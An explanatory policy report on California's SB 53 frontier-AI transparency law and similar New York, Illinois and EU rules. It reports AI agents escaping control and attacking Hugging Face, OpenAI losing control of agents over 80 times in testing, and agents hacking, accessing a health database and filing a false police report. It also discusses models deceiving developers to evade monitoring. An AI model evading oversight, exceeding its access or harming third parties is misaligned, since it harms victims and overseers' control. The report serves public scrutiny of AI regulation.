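Anthropic chose to let METR read its internal records, but a disclosure law requires every company it covers to publish or file information. California enacted the first such US law for frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and the European Union's rules began to apply slightly earlier.

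SB 53 is a much narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom asked for advice after the veto, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented SB 53 as a way to put that approach into practice. But according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, legislators cut a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and dropped a lower revenue threshold of $100 million. The audits would have supplied much of the verification. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

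### Who has to disclose

The enacted text, reproduced in *SB 53* (2025) by the legislative tracking service GovBuddy, applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall only on large developers.

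Outsiders often can't apply this test, because companies tend to keep their training figures secret and a private company may not publish its revenue. The law also doesn't provide for a public list of the companies it covers. If a developer has no framework on its website, readers can't be sure whether it is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, much as readers of NHTSA's index can't tell which vehicle developers should be on it. California may fix this, since its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

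The law concerns only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

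### What the public gets

A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. Using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. Setting and assessing capability thresholds
3. Applying safeguards when a model reaches a threshold
4. Reviewing those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
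5. Using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
6. Updating the framework
7. Protecting unreleased model weights
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Governing all of this internally
10. Managing risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The list resembles the nine components that METR found in companies' voluntary frameworks, and it shares a weakness with NHTSA's twelve elements. A company must describe its approach to each subject, but no item requires a number or sets a minimum standard. A developer could meet the fifth item by writing that it consults outside experts when it considers this useful. Unlike a vehicle developer with a VSSA, it must then do what it wrote.

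The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require it to keep the old text online, so a reader who wants to know what the company removed depends on the company's archive or someone else's copy.

SB 53 is much stricter about timing when a company releases a model. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this information satisfies the requirement.

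If the law covers the model, publishing a system card late, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, is now a violation that anyone can detect by comparing the card's publication date with the model's release date. Calling the release "experimental" would not excuse the delay, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use. The law exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and a company might try to claim that exemption for a "preview" offered to selected customers.

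### What only the state sees

System cards generally cover models that a company releases, but some of the greatest risks may come from models that only its own staff use. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

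SB 53 does not give the office a routine right to see the assessment itself. Officials who read only a summary could miss details like those METR found in Anthropic's private risk report, such as how close the company thought it was to its own threshold.

Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

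- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

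An incident report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A company that learns more later "may" file an amended report, whereas NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires vehicle companies to update certain facts. Anthropic voluntarily corrected its first account of its models' break-ins, but a less open company could leave its report unchanged, provided it had not made a false statement.

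The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was the first prominent test of these definitions. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, and the attack lasted about two and a half days. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state still concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

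This is unsurprising given the text of the law. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident. Property damage alone counts only if it is catastrophic, which in effect means above $1 billion, whereas a robotaxi company must tell NHTSA about a crash that probably caused more than $1,000 in damage. The fourth kind requires no physical harm, but it covers deception aimed at the developer, and this attack is best known for what the agents did to somebody else. A company may therefore not have to report an incident even if it reveals a serious weakness in the company's safeguards.

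Outsiders also cannot count the incidents that companies reported in the law's first year. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first summary until 2027. That summary will be anonymous and aggregated. It might show that the state received five reports, but not which company filed them or whether a particular system card omitted a reported incident.

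### Lies, redactions and employees

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably cover a company that miscounts a survey answer, as Anthropic did, but it would not cover one that knowingly hides a failed test.

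A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it safely can, so readers know that something is missing. METR negotiated roughly the same arrangement for its November reviews. The developer must also keep the full text for five years, which is long enough for investigators to demand it after an accident.

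Employees may also provide evidence. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

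But the additional protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who sees a falsified test result would probably not qualify. Such a rule might also not have covered Uber's test drivers, who knew that jaywalkers were common. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but they don't get the additional protections.

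The Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or file a required document, makes a banned statement, does not report an incident or departs from its own framework. Because these companies have annual revenue above $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation is always less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must not lie either, but the fines apply only to large developers.

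### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York enacted its RAISE Act in late 2025 and Illinois its SB 315 in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three states nearly identical. The main exception is that Illinois requires large developers to have independent audits, a requirement advocates had failed to get into the other two laws.

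The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and extra duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model, both meant to be more detailed than anything the public sees.

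| Rules | What the public sees | What only the regulator sees | Who audits | What a falsehood can cost | From what date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | No compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Incident reports, due within 72 hours | No compulsory audit | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | January 2027 |
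| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | An independent auditor | Civil penalties, enforced much as in California | Enacted in mid-2026 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full frameworks, model reports and serious-incident reports | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can also evaluate models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

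For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU's regulator also gets more to read, but the public may learn more from the California law, which requires developers to publish the whole framework apart from redactions. Under the EU's rules for self-driving vehicles, the regulator likewise sees much more than the public does.

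Even small differences in wording could matter, because an incident that one authority hears about within days may never reach another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often become serious obstacles to legislation.

### The first year under SB 53

Major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily before the law. The legislature acknowledged this in the bill but objected that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. Since January 2026, the law has allowed a company to be fined for ignoring its own framework.

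Disclosure laws do not make every safety promise on a developer's website enforceable, so it is important to know which document the law binds. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Two months later, it removed its promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

The first well-known allegation of a breach also came in February 2026. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability, and the group argued that this rating triggered protections against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the protections were necessary only for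 a model that could also work independently for long periods. Both sides accepted the rating but disagreed about what the framework required. Only the Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty in such a case, and the court would have to interpret the developer's own wording.

The Hugging Face attack led California Attorney General Rob Bonta to open an investigation in September and subpoena OpenAI at the start of October, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued in November, alleging that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

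According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Readers could not have worked out that figure from a framework or system card. Bonta complains that even with subpoenas, his office received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI had asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

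The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. Unfair competition claims can rest on a breach of another statute, so this one could still rest on SB 53, but the citations show that the state had other ways to challenge a misleading safety claim. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, so private groups must rely on those other laws. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, under the same unfair competition law.

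Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library, access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police, citing the New York Times, the BBC and ABC News for these three. Much of what the public knows about AI incidents in SB 53's first year came from victims, journalists and the companies' own announcements, and little of it came from the reporting system the law created.

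### Whether the law rewards vague promises

In 2024, Anthropic finished its tests three days late. A large developer that did the same now would break the law if SB 53 covered the framework that set the deadline. A competitor that had promised to test "as appropriate" could wait a year and still comply. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, so a harmless three-day delay might cost very little, but a company lawyer would still have good reason to prefer the vaguer wording. The good-faith exemption strengthens this incentive because it protects honest statements but not honest failures to follow a framework.

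It is much less clear that companies have responded this way. Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds vaguer before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite included some precise commitments, such as a schedule for risk reports. Comparing each criterion in SaferAI's ratings from shortly before the law took effect with its July 2026 update would show whether companies had replaced "will" with "may", but it could not prove that the law was the reason.

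Vague wording in a framework also protects a company only from the charge that it broke the framework. The ban on misleading statements applies to whatever else the company publishes. If a developer writes in a blog post that it monitors every test around the clock when nobody was watching, a vague framework is no defence. The ban may therefore be the more useful half of the law for outsiders, but as with any rule against lying, a company can avoid it by making fewer definite claims.

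Supporters of SB 53 reply that detailed rules would have been worse. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, argues in more detail that lawmakers who act early may fix the wrong rules in place, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Flexible duties are meant to ease this dilemma. Companies have most of the expertise, so they choose their methods and disclose the evidence behind them, and governments check the claims and use what they learn to write later rules.

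Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. This gives some of them an interest in the approach succeeding, but the report acknowledges what is unfinished. It says California still has to make good decisions about which companies to cover and how detailed a framework should be. It also concludes that the state needs stronger evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

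The first year supports part of the argument for a flexible approach. A rule written in 2025 that listed specific tests would probably have focused on biological weapons and misuse by people, and could easily have omitted the risk of a model breaking out of its own developer's test. SB 53 at least required large developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use. But the argument depends on evidence reaching the government, and the most important incident of the year fell outside the duty to report. Officials learned that the reporting threshold was too high because the victim and OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the flexible approach contributed little to that discovery.

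Flexibility also works only if later rules follow. NHTSA left its voluntary guidance for vehicles unchanged for years, but California has moved faster. In September 2026, Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### Proposed state standards and the White House accord

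The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards instead of each company setting its own, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting a model down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

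Baseline standards would directly address companies' incentive to be vague. If the state required tests every three months, a company would gain nothing by promising them "as appropriate". It is hard to write standards that don't become obsolete, a problem SB 53 avoided by leaving the content to companies. A baseline might work best for matters that change slowly, such as how soon to report an incident, who can stop a release and how long to keep test records.

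These are still proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, but California has already passed two laws that would help carry them out. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office considers these the country's first standards for independent AI audits. A public register would at least let outsiders see who is qualified to replace an auditor that is too lenient.

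SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and KPMG warns that the Trump administration may challenge state AI laws. The administration's own approach is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Duball describes as a self-regulatory framework. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

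The White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

In January, anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. A company without one will have missed a clear deadline, as four signatories of the Seoul commitments did, but the accord is voluntary, so the company may face only some embarrassment. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards, so a company could choose its auditor, and agree on what the auditor may see, before anyone has settled what a satisfactory result would be.
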